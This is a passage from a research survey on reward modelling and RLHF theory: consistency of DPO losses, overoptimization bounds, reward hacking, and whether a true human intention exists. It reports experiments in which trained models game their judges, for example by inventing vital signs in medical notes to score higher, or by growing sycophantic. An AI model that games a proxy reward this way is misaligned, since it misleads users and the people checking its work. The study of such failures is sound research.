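They prove that if a nondecreasing function Γ, continuous at zero, gives an H-consistency bound for every model in H and every distribution of comparisons, then Γ(t) is at least 1 for every t. The bound then guarantees only that the excess ranking error is at most 100%, which is true of any model. The proof builds on a similar 2023 result for linear models and neural networks. After that earlier result, Mao and colleagues proposed letting a model decline to rank some pairs.

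The proof uses a single pair of answers.

1. Choose a pair whose scores differ by at most 0.001 under every model in H, and suppose that all comparisons are of this pair and all labelers prefer y′.
2. Some model in H ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest attainable ranking error is 0. The zero function gives a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as choosing y, so its error is 1.
3. The zero function's logistic loss is log 2, or 0.6931. The best model in H can do no better than log(1 + exp(−0.001)), or 0.6926. The excess loss is therefore at most 0.0005.
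4. With only one pair there is nothing to trade off, so both minimizability gaps are zero. The bound then requires Γ(0.0005) to be at least 1.
5. The same argument works for pairs that are harder and harder to separate, so Γ must be at least 1 at excess losses as close to zero as we like. Since Γ is continuous at zero and never decreases, it is at least 1 everywhere.

The argument doesn't depend on how ties are counted, because under the first assumption there is also a model that scores y strictly above y′ with excess loss at most 0.001.

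Mohri and Zhong say that large language models naturally satisfy the second assumption because they respond continuously to their inputs. This is plausible for models with limits on their weights, but it can't hold if developers can multiply all the scores by any constant, since a large enough constant would make even a tiny difference large. The assumption also needs infinitely many possible pairs. If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs, and some pair is the hardest to separate. A useful bound can then exist, but if the models can separate that pair by only 0.001, the excess error could still be 2,000 times the excess loss.

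Mohri and Zhong prove that minimizing DPO's loss is consistent if the data contain finitely many pairs, labelers never disagree, some model ranks every pair correctly, and developers can scale up that model's scores without limit. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, whose assumptions rule out unlimited scaling.

### Demanding a margin

If tiny score differences cause the problem, one solution is to forbid them. Suppose every model in H separates the scores of every pair by at least γ, and for each pair and either order, some model in H separates them by exactly γ. Mohri and Zhong prove that, apart from the minimizability gaps, the excess ranking error is then at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ. But a neural network can hardly meet this condition. If it prefers y for one prompt and y′ for another, and its scores change continuously between the prompts, then y and y′ must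 have equal scores somewhere in between.

They therefore put the margin in the loss instead. Let Φ be the logistic loss, and replace Φ(w·Δh) with Φ(w·Δh − γ), so that a correct ranking still has a substantial loss unless its lead exceeds γ. Writing R_γ for the average of the new loss and M_γ(H) for its minimizability gap, they prove that

R(h) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ [R_γ(h) − R_γ*(H) + M_γ(H)]/Φ(−γ) + A_γ(H).

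The last term measures how much the margin weakens the guarantee. It equals the lowest shifted loss that H can achieve on each pair, averaged over pairs and divided by Φ(−γ), minus the corresponding average for the ranking error.

Substituting the definitions of M, M_γ and A_γ into this bound cancels most of the terms and leaves R(h) ≤ R_γ(h)/Φ(−γ). With γ = 0, this is the spam filter bound, in which the error rate is at most the logistic loss divided by log 2. The margin doesn't help with the pair in the proof either, because with γ = 1, A_γ(H) is 0.9994 for that pair and the bound still allows an error of 1. If labelers split 60% to 40% on a pair, the bound is at least 96% for any model, although even the wrong ranking has an error of only 60%.

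For pairs that a model already ranks correctly, a larger margin loosens the bound. Any benefit must come from training, which pushes scores further apart when the loss requires a margin between them.

A fixed margin also forces the model to find a difference between answers that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware objective, SA-DPO, avoids this by making the margin proportional to how different the answers are:

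log(1 + exp(−(w·Δh − τ·d(y, y′)))).

Here Δh is DPO's score difference, d is a distance between the answers, such as one based on numerical representations of their meaning, and τ sets the size of the margin. The required margin is smallest for near-synonyms, the pairs that make the negative theorem possible. This is reasonable if their order doesn't matter, but "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" may also be close by such a measure, and a user would care a great deal which one the chatbot ranked higher.

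The new objective produced modest improvements in experiments. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on the public dataset UltraFeedback and measured how often each method's ranking of test pairs matched the labels.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO (fixed margin) | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers far apart in meaning | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Answers close in meaning | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
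| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

With another model and dataset, the share of test pairs whose lead exceeded a chosen margin rose from 58% under DPO to 72% under SA-DPO. The SA-DPO version of that model also won 58.5% of comparisons with the DPO version on the same open-ended prompts, as judged by PairRM, a model trained to compare answers. This win rate therefore measures quality by another learned proxy.

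### Worst cases and ordinary training

The negative theorem shows that no single conversion from excess loss to excess ranking error works for every distribution. It does not show that training on a particular dataset will fail. Training would immediately move away from the zero function used in the proof, because the slope of the logistic loss at a tie pushes the scores in the right direction. For each pair in the proof, a model must rank the pair correctly if its excess loss is close enough to zero. How close depends on the pair, so the proof uses a sequence of increasingly hard pairs.

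Mohri and Zhong's abstract goes further and states that the ranking error can stay high even when the loss itself goes to zero. The simple bound rules this out. For example, if the average logistic loss is 0.05, the model puts at most 7.2% of pairs in the wrong order. In the proof, the loss never falls below 0.69, so a developer who looked at the loss itself, rather than its distance from an unknown minimum, would have no reason for confidence.

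The harm from inseparable pairs also depends on how common they are. If they make up 2% of comparisons, they can add at most two percentage points to the ranking error. In Mohri and Zhong's experiments, ordinary DPO ranked more than 70% of both the similar and the dissimilar test pairs correctly, so the worst case was not typical there. However, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* cites 2024 work in which methods such as DPO often improved preference accuracy only modestly, and suggests that the starting model may be partly responsible.

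Disagreement among labelers is harder to dismiss as a worst case. The three-answer example needs only two groups with different tastes, and the failure occurs at the exact minimum of the loss, where a developer would expect the fit to be best. But it does less damage, adding about 7 errors per 100 comparisons.

The developer collects labels to find out which answers are helpful, but the 0-1 pairwise ranking loss only measures how often the reward model disagrees with the labels. If the model favors flattery because the labelers did, this does not count as an error in any of the theorems about ranking error. Gölz and colleagues get closer to helpfulness by bounding average utility, but their bound depends on the assumption that people tend to choose the answers that benefit them.

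## Extending the theory from reward models to trained systems

A chatbot's developer needs more than a reward model that ranks labeled pairs well. The developer next trains the chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model, which changes its answers. To cover this step, the theory needs a theorem that bounds how far the trained chatbot can fall short when the reward model is slightly wrong.

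Classification theory has no such theorem because training a classifier doesn't change the data it classifies. If a spam filter makes a certain mistake on one message in a hundred, that mistake adds one percentage point to its error rate, however long training continues. But a chatbot trained against a reward model learns to write answers that the model scores too highly, so a reward model that misjudges one answer in a hundred at first can end up misjudging most of them.

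*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. In its simplest model, good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad outputs have −1. A surrogate judge gives good outputs 0 and bad outputs γ, so it prefers the bad ones. If γ is 1 and the base model writes bad outputs 1% of the time, the judge's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04, and the judge misorders only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs.

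As before, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × score). But β is now the optimization pressure, which is the reciprocal of the earlier penalty coefficient. After training against the judge, the share of bad outputs is 0.01e^β/(0.01e^β + 0.99), which is about 7% at β = 2, 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10.

### A bound with a coverage factor

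Let h be the true reward, r the reward model and π the base model. Dandapanthula and colleagues score any system μ by its average true reward minus the KL penalty:

J(μ) = E_μ[h] − KL(μ ‖ π)/β.

The ideal system, π_h, is the one that training on h itself would produce. The actual system, π_r, comes from training on r. Its regret is J(π_h) − J(π_r). If people label outputs drawn from a distribution ρ, then

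J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r).

- **The recalibration error, Var_ρ(h − r),** is the variance of the reward model's error on outputs drawn from ρ. A reward model that scores every output five points too high has no error in this sense, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the trained system.
- **The coverage factor, C,** compares ρ with the systems that training on a mixture of r and h would produce, from π_r at one end to π_h at the other. It is the largest number of times more likely any output is under one of these systems than under ρ.
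- **The pressure, β,** appears as a multiplier, and it also tends to raise C, because stronger training moves the outputs further from the base model.

The proof has three steps. First, the regret equals KL(π_r ‖ π_h)/β. Second, this quantity equals β/2 times a weighted average of the variance of h − r under the systems between π_r and π_h, with most weight near π_r. Third, none of these systems produces any output more than C times as often as ρ does, so the variance under each is at most C times the variance under ρ.

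In the example with 1% bad outputs, if the developer labels outputs from the base model, the recalibration error is 0.0396 at every pressure, and the other quantities are as follows.

| β | Bad outputs after training | Coverage factor | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 7 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 60% | 60 | 5.9 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 100 | 19.7 | 1.45 |

The bound is loose at high pressure, but it correctly shows that a small error that is tolerable at β = 2 is ruinous at β = 10.

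The calibration bound for a spam filter needs no coverage factor, because the mail stays the same. It also requires much less of the surrogate loss. The logistic loss is very different from the 0-1 loss, yet minimizing it over all functions also minimizes the 0-1 loss. The new theorem requires r to be close to h itself, up to an additive constant. A reward model equal to 2h ranks every output correctly, but half of its score counts as error under the theorem. This is reasonable because training on 2h at pressure β is the same as training on h at pressure 2β.

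Zero regret here means only that the system is the best one at the chosen KL penalty. A weaker penalty might allow a better system, so zero regret guarantees less than zero excess error does for a spam filter.

### Choosing which outputs to label

The developer controls one distribution in the theorem, ρ, by deciding which outputs to send to experts. Developers usually have experts label the base model's own outputs, which works badly when the judge makes its errors on rare outputs. Suppose the 1% of outputs that are bad fall into 100 equally common kinds, and each label corrects the judge only on the kind it belongs to. The developer would need about 52,000 labels on average to see every kind. Even if the developer could sample only bad outputs, this would take about 520 labels.

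Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling. They assume that the true reward h and the corrected reward r each differ from the original judge j by an amount with a standard deviation of at most M on the judge-trained system's outputs, and a range of at most S. For each output, they calculate the highest probability that a system trained on any such reward could give it. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives the envelope, and no other choice of ρ has a lower worst-case coverage factor. In the example with 100 kinds, if the pressure is high enough, about 1,500 labels from the envelope suffice to find every kind with 95% probability.

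To sample from the envelope, the developer trains a system against the uncorrected judge, draws outputs from the system, and keeps each one with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. If β × S is 3 and M is large enough not to matter, the method is about ten times as likely to keep an output with probability 0.001 as one with probability 0.5. The resulting sample includes outputs that training made very rare as well as those it made common.

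In the first of two main experiments, Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, wrote medical notes from transcripts of doctors talking with patients. A larger Qwen model scored each note for completeness. Its scoring rules rewarded recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other readings, all invented, and the larger model gave it 18 out of 18 points.

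For each method, an editing model rewrote the judge's scoring rules after seeing eight labeled notes, and the researchers then trained the note writer on the new rules. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, stood in for the physicians whose reviews would have defined the true reward. The results after 128 training updates, averaged over three repetitions, were:

| Note writer | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Original judge's score (0 to 1) |
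|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Trained after labeling base-model notes | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Trained after labeling envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

With base-model labels, the judge's score rose most and quality fell. The rewritten rules help explain the difference. Rules based on envelope notes gave no credit for vital signs if any number was invented, while rules based on ordinary notes only reduced or capped the credit. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three repetitions, and the 95% interval for the difference in invention rates runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

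The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A Qwen model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. Before training, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The researchers told the judge to reward agreement and computed the effect of training exactly, without changing any weights. At β = 4, training on the judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 labels drawn from the base model, compared with 2.1% after 256 from the envelope. Labeling all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

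Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried a simpler method, labeling outputs straight from the judge-trained system without the extra weighting, and it did nearly as well. Its sycophancy error was 4.8% after 256 labels. In the medical task, after 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs with this method, compared with 4 with the envelope and 29 with base-model labels. The weighting mattered in simulations where the judge overrated four kinds of bad output by different amounts. The judge-trained system mostly produced the most overrated kind, so labeling its outputs corrected only that kind. The experiments are therefore better evidence for labeling what optimization will produce than for the envelope's exact weights. Developers who collect new labels between rounds of RLHF already do something similar.

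### Proxies that optimization can never make harmful

A coverage factor is necessary only if the proxy sometimes ranks a worse system above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when there are proxies that never do this. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

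Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then earns an average of 0.5 from both the proxy and the owner, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner.

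The general theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It applies to any set of these policies that contains an open set, meaning that for some policy, the set also contains every policy close enough to it. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Three sets that qualify are:

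- all stationary policies;
- all those whose value is within some fixed positive distance of the best;
- all those that are nearly deterministic.

So a developer can't escape the theorem by considering only policies that already do well on the proxy.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions define different directions, and the policy's frequencies can change slightly in every direction, some small change raises the policy's value under one function and lowers it under the other.

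Because a finite set of policies has gaps, two reward functions can rank its policies differently without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues found that on any finite set, including the set of all deterministic policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. A chatbot's policy can change gradually, so the set of policies it can reach is infinite. But that set doesn't contain an open set, because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. Infinite sets of this kind sometimes allow unhackable pairs and sometimes don't.

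Unhackability is a much stricter standard than consistency, and the logistic loss would fail it. A filter that classifies every message correctly with a margin of 0.01 has a logistic loss of 0.688. Another that is right on 95% of messages with a margin of 5, and wrong on the rest with a margin of −0.1, makes more errors but has a lower loss of 0.044. This does not contradict the calibration theorem, which guarantees a low error rate only as the loss approaches its minimum.

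Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find those policies. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimization. Any positive guarantee must then specify how much optimization is safe, which requires an assumption about the distance between the proxy and the true reward.

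### Stopping early and staying near the base policy

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measure the distance between the proxy and the true reward as an angle. They remove any part of each reward function that doesn't affect how policies compare, then treat what remains as a direction. They assume that the angle between the two directions is at most θ.

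At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, this also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, because no action can have a probability below zero, and it has to move along that boundary instead. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall.

If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, no reward function within θ of the proxy can fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. Progress on the proxy per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, so the developer should stop when it drops below sin θ times the rate along the proxy's own direction. That threshold is half the rate if θ is 30°, and 17% of it if θ is 10°. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for training methods whose progress slows steadily, this rule selects the policy on the training path with the best worst-case true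 reward.

In simulations of small worlds such as grids and trees, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases without the stopping rule. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as the reward would begin to fall under any reward function within the angle. It therefore suits tasks where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

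Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume instead that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r on the behavior of a base policy, the policy in use before training. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars help manage traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while the cars drive much as people do, but the correlation breaks down when the cars are trained only to maximize it.

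This definition excludes the judge from the opening example. Its mean squared error was only 0.04, but its correlation with the true reward was −1 because the only distinction it made was backwards. Neither low average error nor positive correlation guarantees the other.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward when training includes a penalty based on the χ² divergence. To compute this divergence, take the relative change in how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there, square it, and average over the base policy's behavior. A bound of this kind follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations. If the proxy rises by g and the divergence is D, the true reward rises by at least

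r·g − √((1 − r²)·D).

The first term is the part of the true reward that changes with the proxy, and the second is the most that the unrelated part can fall. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must improve slightly if D is 1.5, but the bound allows it to fall by up to 0.4 if D is 4.

The usual KL penalty is weaker than a χ² penalty against rare, extreme outputs. In Kwa and colleagues' example, the policy made extreme rewards a million times as likely with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats, whereas its χ² divergence would be about 1,000. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing changes in how often a policy visits each state gave better true reward than the standard penalty on action probabilities in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. The χ² version was also less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

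### Training a reward model against its worst case

A developer could also build the later training into the choice of reward model. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to choose the reward model R̂ that solves

min over R̂ of max over π of |V_π(R) − V_π(R̂)|,

where V_π(R) is policy π's total true reward and V_π(R̂) its total according to the model. If the largest gap is ε, the policy that looks best to the model is within 2ε of the best policy by the true reward.

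The condition is demanding because, if the policies include a chatbot for each possible answer that always gives that answer, the largest gap equals the model's largest error on any single answer. The condition then amounts to assuming that the error is "never more than 0.1", and justifying that assumption was the original problem. Dann and colleagues relax the condition with a bound that multiplies the average error on the training data by a coverage constant, which again depends on how much more often a situation might arise under some policy than in the data.

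The paper describes a practical loop: fit the reward model, train a policy against it, show people what the policy does, add their corrections to the data, and repeat. This doesn't quite solve the stated problem, because a policy that maximizes the model's score will find behavior the model overrates but avoid behavior it underrates, where the gap may be largest. The experiments tested learned simulators of physical control tasks, such as a swinging pole, not reward models for chatbots.

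### When the assumptions about the true reward are false

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, reaches the strongest conclusion, but from some of the strongest assumptions. The class of reward models must contain the true reward, and people must choose according to it, following the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to longer lists. Under every reward in the class, the best answer must also beat all others by at least a fixed margin. The expected loss from picking the fitted model's top answer then shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, even if all of them come from the base model. Rare answers don't cause lasting errors because, with enough data, only the true reward fits the comparisons. The coverage factor also stays finite, but it can be large. If scores lie between −B and B and the pressure times B is 5, an answer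 can become about 22,000 times as likely.

Each of the positive results ties the true reward to something the developer has.

| Result | Assumed tie | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope sampling (Dandapanthula and colleagues) | The true reward differs from the judge by a limited amount | The labels miss outputs that matter |
| Early stopping (Karwowski and colleagues) | The angle between proxy and truth is at most θ | Training stops too late, and the harm can be as great as without the rule |
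| χ² penalty (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Proxy and truth have correlation r under the base policy | The penalty is too weak to prevent a fall below the base policy |
| Learning the best answer (Kang) | The true reward is in the fitted class | More comparisons lead to the wrong answer |

Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that their closeness assumption "typically cannot be verified". In their simulations, they set the limits M and S using the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. Even their two main experiments relied on a ground truth that a computer could supply, either another model's rating or a verified answer.

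Suppose first that a true reward exists but is further from the judge than the developer assumed. The main inequality still holds, because it is true for any r and h, but the developer no longer knows the coverage factor. The developer can check part of it by comparing how often the trained system writes an output with how often that output appears in the labeled data, and by having experts judge what the system writes. The other part depends on the ideal system, which nobody can run. Testing therefore tends to reveal answers that the judge overrates, but an excellent kind of answer that the judge underrates may never appear.

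The labels can also be wrong. If physicians consistently prefer notes that sound thorough, their ratings measure a function h′ other than h. A reward model that learned h′ perfectly would still have an error of h − h′. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the labeled outputs, β = 5, and the coverage factor is 10, the bound on regret is 2.5 × 10 × 0.04 = 1, and more labels of the same kind would not lower it.

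The impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues is less vulnerable to such mistakes because it applies whichever reward function is the true one. A developer can know that a proxy is hackable on a large enough set of policies if it ranks them even slightly differently from the true reward, without knowing what the true reward is. The advice to label the outputs of an optimized system also still applies, because it only requires people to notice that a blood pressure reading was made up.

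The positive guarantees weaken most if there is no true reward. Dann and colleagues write that in RLHF "there is no true reward function R", but a few lines later they use R for the human's true intent and put it in their objective. If no such function exists, the gap they propose to minimize is undefined, and so is the regret in the coverage theorem. A developer could still apply the theorem to several candidate functions and require a small regret under each, but this works only if the candidates nearly agree. If the difference between two candidates has a standard deviation of 1 on the labeled outputs, then the difference between any reward model and at least one of them has a standard deviation of at least 0.5, so no choice of labels can make both bounds small.

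## The view that there is no fixed intention to approximate

The guarantees for trained chatbots compare a reward model with a true reward that the developer can't observe. On the fourth view, this true reward often doesn't exist. A developer wants a helpful chatbot, but that goal doesn't determine the value of every possible answer, or even which of two answers is better. If this view is right, no number of labels could show how far the reward model is from the goal.

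On this view, even a single person judging carefully may have no fixed intention about an answer until someone asks. This is a stronger claim than saying that people may report their intentions badly or intend different things from one another.

### Plans with parts left open

The philosopher Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of plans that are usually incomplete. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he gives the example of planning to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening without having decided how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine but allows a taxi or a bus later. Until he weighs speed and convenience against cost and picks one, neither the taxi nor the bus is what he intends. People can even settle on one of several options they find equally attractive, as Bratman notes in *Two Faces of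 Intention*, so their desires and beliefs need not determine the choice in advance.

A developer's plan for a chatbot has similar gaps. It may require correct arithmetic and rule out help with building a bomb, but it probably doesn't settle whether the chatbot should tell a grieving user that an earlier visit to the vet would have saved the cat. Whoever decides that question when it comes up adds to the plan. A labeler may do this when comparing a frank answer with a gentle one. In that case, the reward model approximates an intention that didn't exist before the labeling.

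Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) uses a shopping list to separate two kinds of mistake. In the version in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention*, a detective follows a shopper and lists what is in the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list. But if the shopper's list says butter and the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in the shopping, and changing the list wouldn't fix it.

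In RLHF, the reward model serves as both lists. It first records labelers' choices, like the detective's list, and then directs the chatbot's training, like the shopper's. An error in the record therefore becomes an instruction. If the labelers had no view about some kind of answer, the reward model still scores it, and training pushes the chatbot toward or away from it as if the developer had asked for that. However, a shopper whose list says only "fruit" makes no mistake by buying pears instead of apples.

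### Past judgments and new cases

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) questions whether past uses of a rule determine how it applies to new cases. Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The argument challenges a reply that a developer might make, that thousands of past judgments show what "helpful" means and that this meaning settles the new cases.

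Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every past answer fits both operations. Recalling the instructions for addition doesn't settle which one the person meant, because the skeptic can reinterpret the words in the instructions too. The person's tendency to answer 125 doesn't settle it either, because people also tend to make certain mistakes, so a tendency to give an answer doesn't show that they should give it.

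The two-kinds view also allows for a case where two intentions fit all the labelers' comparisons, but it rests on the assumption that one of them is correct. Kripke's skeptic denies that any fact about the developer makes either correct.

This argument can't support the fourth view by itself, because it also applies to addition, and so to counting misfiled emails, yet hardly anyone concludes that a spam filter has no definite error rate. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein answers that agreement in a community's practice sets the standard for following a rule correctly. Nearly everyone trained in arithmetic answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, but people who compare two chatbot answers often disagree. On this account, "helpful" has a definite standard where people's judgments converge and might lack one where they don't. Experiments can measure how often those judgments converge.

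### What behavior leaves open

Even a complete record of someone's behavior would not reveal a reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains behavior as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases. A labeler who always picks the more flattering answer might want flattery and choose well, want accuracy and mistake flattery for it, or dislike flattery and reliably choose the answer they like less.

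Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behavior under some planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but here that doesn't help. Three of the simplest explanations are useless:

- The person's reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it.
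- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Both parts of the previous explanation are reversed, so the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

A short program can build each of these explanations from a description of the behavior. Any full explanation must contain enough information to reproduce that behavior, so none can be much simpler than these. A sensible explanation also has to distinguish the person's mistakes from their goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann expect to make it more complex. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the complexity about the same, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. These claims are only partly formal, because complexity depends on the programming language.

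The theorem shows that nobody can identify a reward from behavior alone, but it assumes that the person has a reward function, so it doesn't show that the reward is absent. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" that they can't get from observation, and note that people often agree about who is acting irrationally. The Bradley-Terry model is one such assumption, since it rules out labelers who reliably choose the worse answer. The theorem therefore helps the fourth view only by removing one argument against it, namely that a hidden reward must exist because behavior reveals it.

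### Comparisons that no single score can represent

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target because people build them from more basic reasons and values, and sometimes leave them incomplete. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither option is better without thinking the two are equally good. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps.

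A small improvement can distinguish a gap from a tie. If the two countries were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in the secure country would make it the better choice. For many people, the extra money wouldn't make it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) calls such options "on a par" and notes that small improvements don't settle the choice between them.

No single score can reproduce this pattern. Let A be the secure country, A⁺ the same country with the extra $100, and B the democracy. The person prefers A⁺ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. If A and B have equal scores, A⁺ must score higher than B. If their scores differ, one ranks above the other. Either way, the score implies a preference the person doesn't have. A reward model has the same problem with a frank answer and a gentle one, since fixing a typo in the gentle answer may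 improve it without making it better than the frank one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options on each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then choose. The weighing depends on context and can leave some options unranked. In narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or solving math homework, people usually know how to trade one value against another, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function there. Their objection is strongest for a general assistant that advises someone for years, because that person's preferences may change through learning, reflection or drift.

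They still give AI systems a target. They propose that the people affected by a system agree on norms for its role, such as the standards of a good assistant. This proposal is close to the "values" entry in Gabriel's list. But such norms also have to cover new cases, so they can have gaps.

### Labelers who missed a swapped answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether labelers keep track of their own choices. The method comes from a 2005 psychology experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and the researchers secretly switched some of their choices. The participants noticed only 13% of the switches.

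Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some comparisons, Wu showed participants one answer, told them they had selected it, and asked why. Four times per person, it was actually the answer they had rejected. Participants objected in only 18 of these 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The rejected answer shown in its place described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

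| Reason the participant gave | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was the wrong answer | 18 |
| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 69 |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 |
| Too vague to match to either | 71 |

The 42 reasons that described the swapped answer are the best evidence here that people invent reasons on the spot. The 69 that described the original answer suggest that people retained something from their first judgment. Nine people who never objected described the trick in a later questionnaire, so some may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. Wu did not ask anyone to make the same choice twice, so the experiment doesn't show how often the original choice was arbitrary. In ordinary labeling, the software would already have recorded the original choice.

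Replacing people with AI judges did not solve the problem. Wu tested 15 language models released in 2024 and 2025. When the experimenter calmly told the models they had made a choice they hadn't made, nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But when the experimenter stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

Wu also measured how much unreliable labels harm a reward model, by randomly reversing some labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. For the smaller of two reward models, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. For the smaller model, it fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when 33%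 were wrong.

Label noise can shrink the difference between two answers' scores without changing their ranking. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. If someone reverses 30% of the labels at random, A still wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. The score difference that minimizes logistic loss falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but A stays ahead. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the noise does harm when sampling error reverses these smaller differences.

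To measure that harm, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward model trained on unaltered labels as the gold reward model. Selecting the best of 64 answers with that model raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were reversed and disappeared at 50%, although the corrupted model's own score kept rising with the number of answers sampled. But labels contain no information at 50% reversal, and accuracy had fallen to chance, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem. The gold model was also fitted to human labels, so the experiment can't show whether those labels reflected real preferences.

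Errors on close comparisons did more damage. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. This matters if people's preferences are least settled when two answers are close. However, labelers with no preference would choose at random and reverse only about half of the close pairs, so they would do less damage.

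### Ratings that changed the second time

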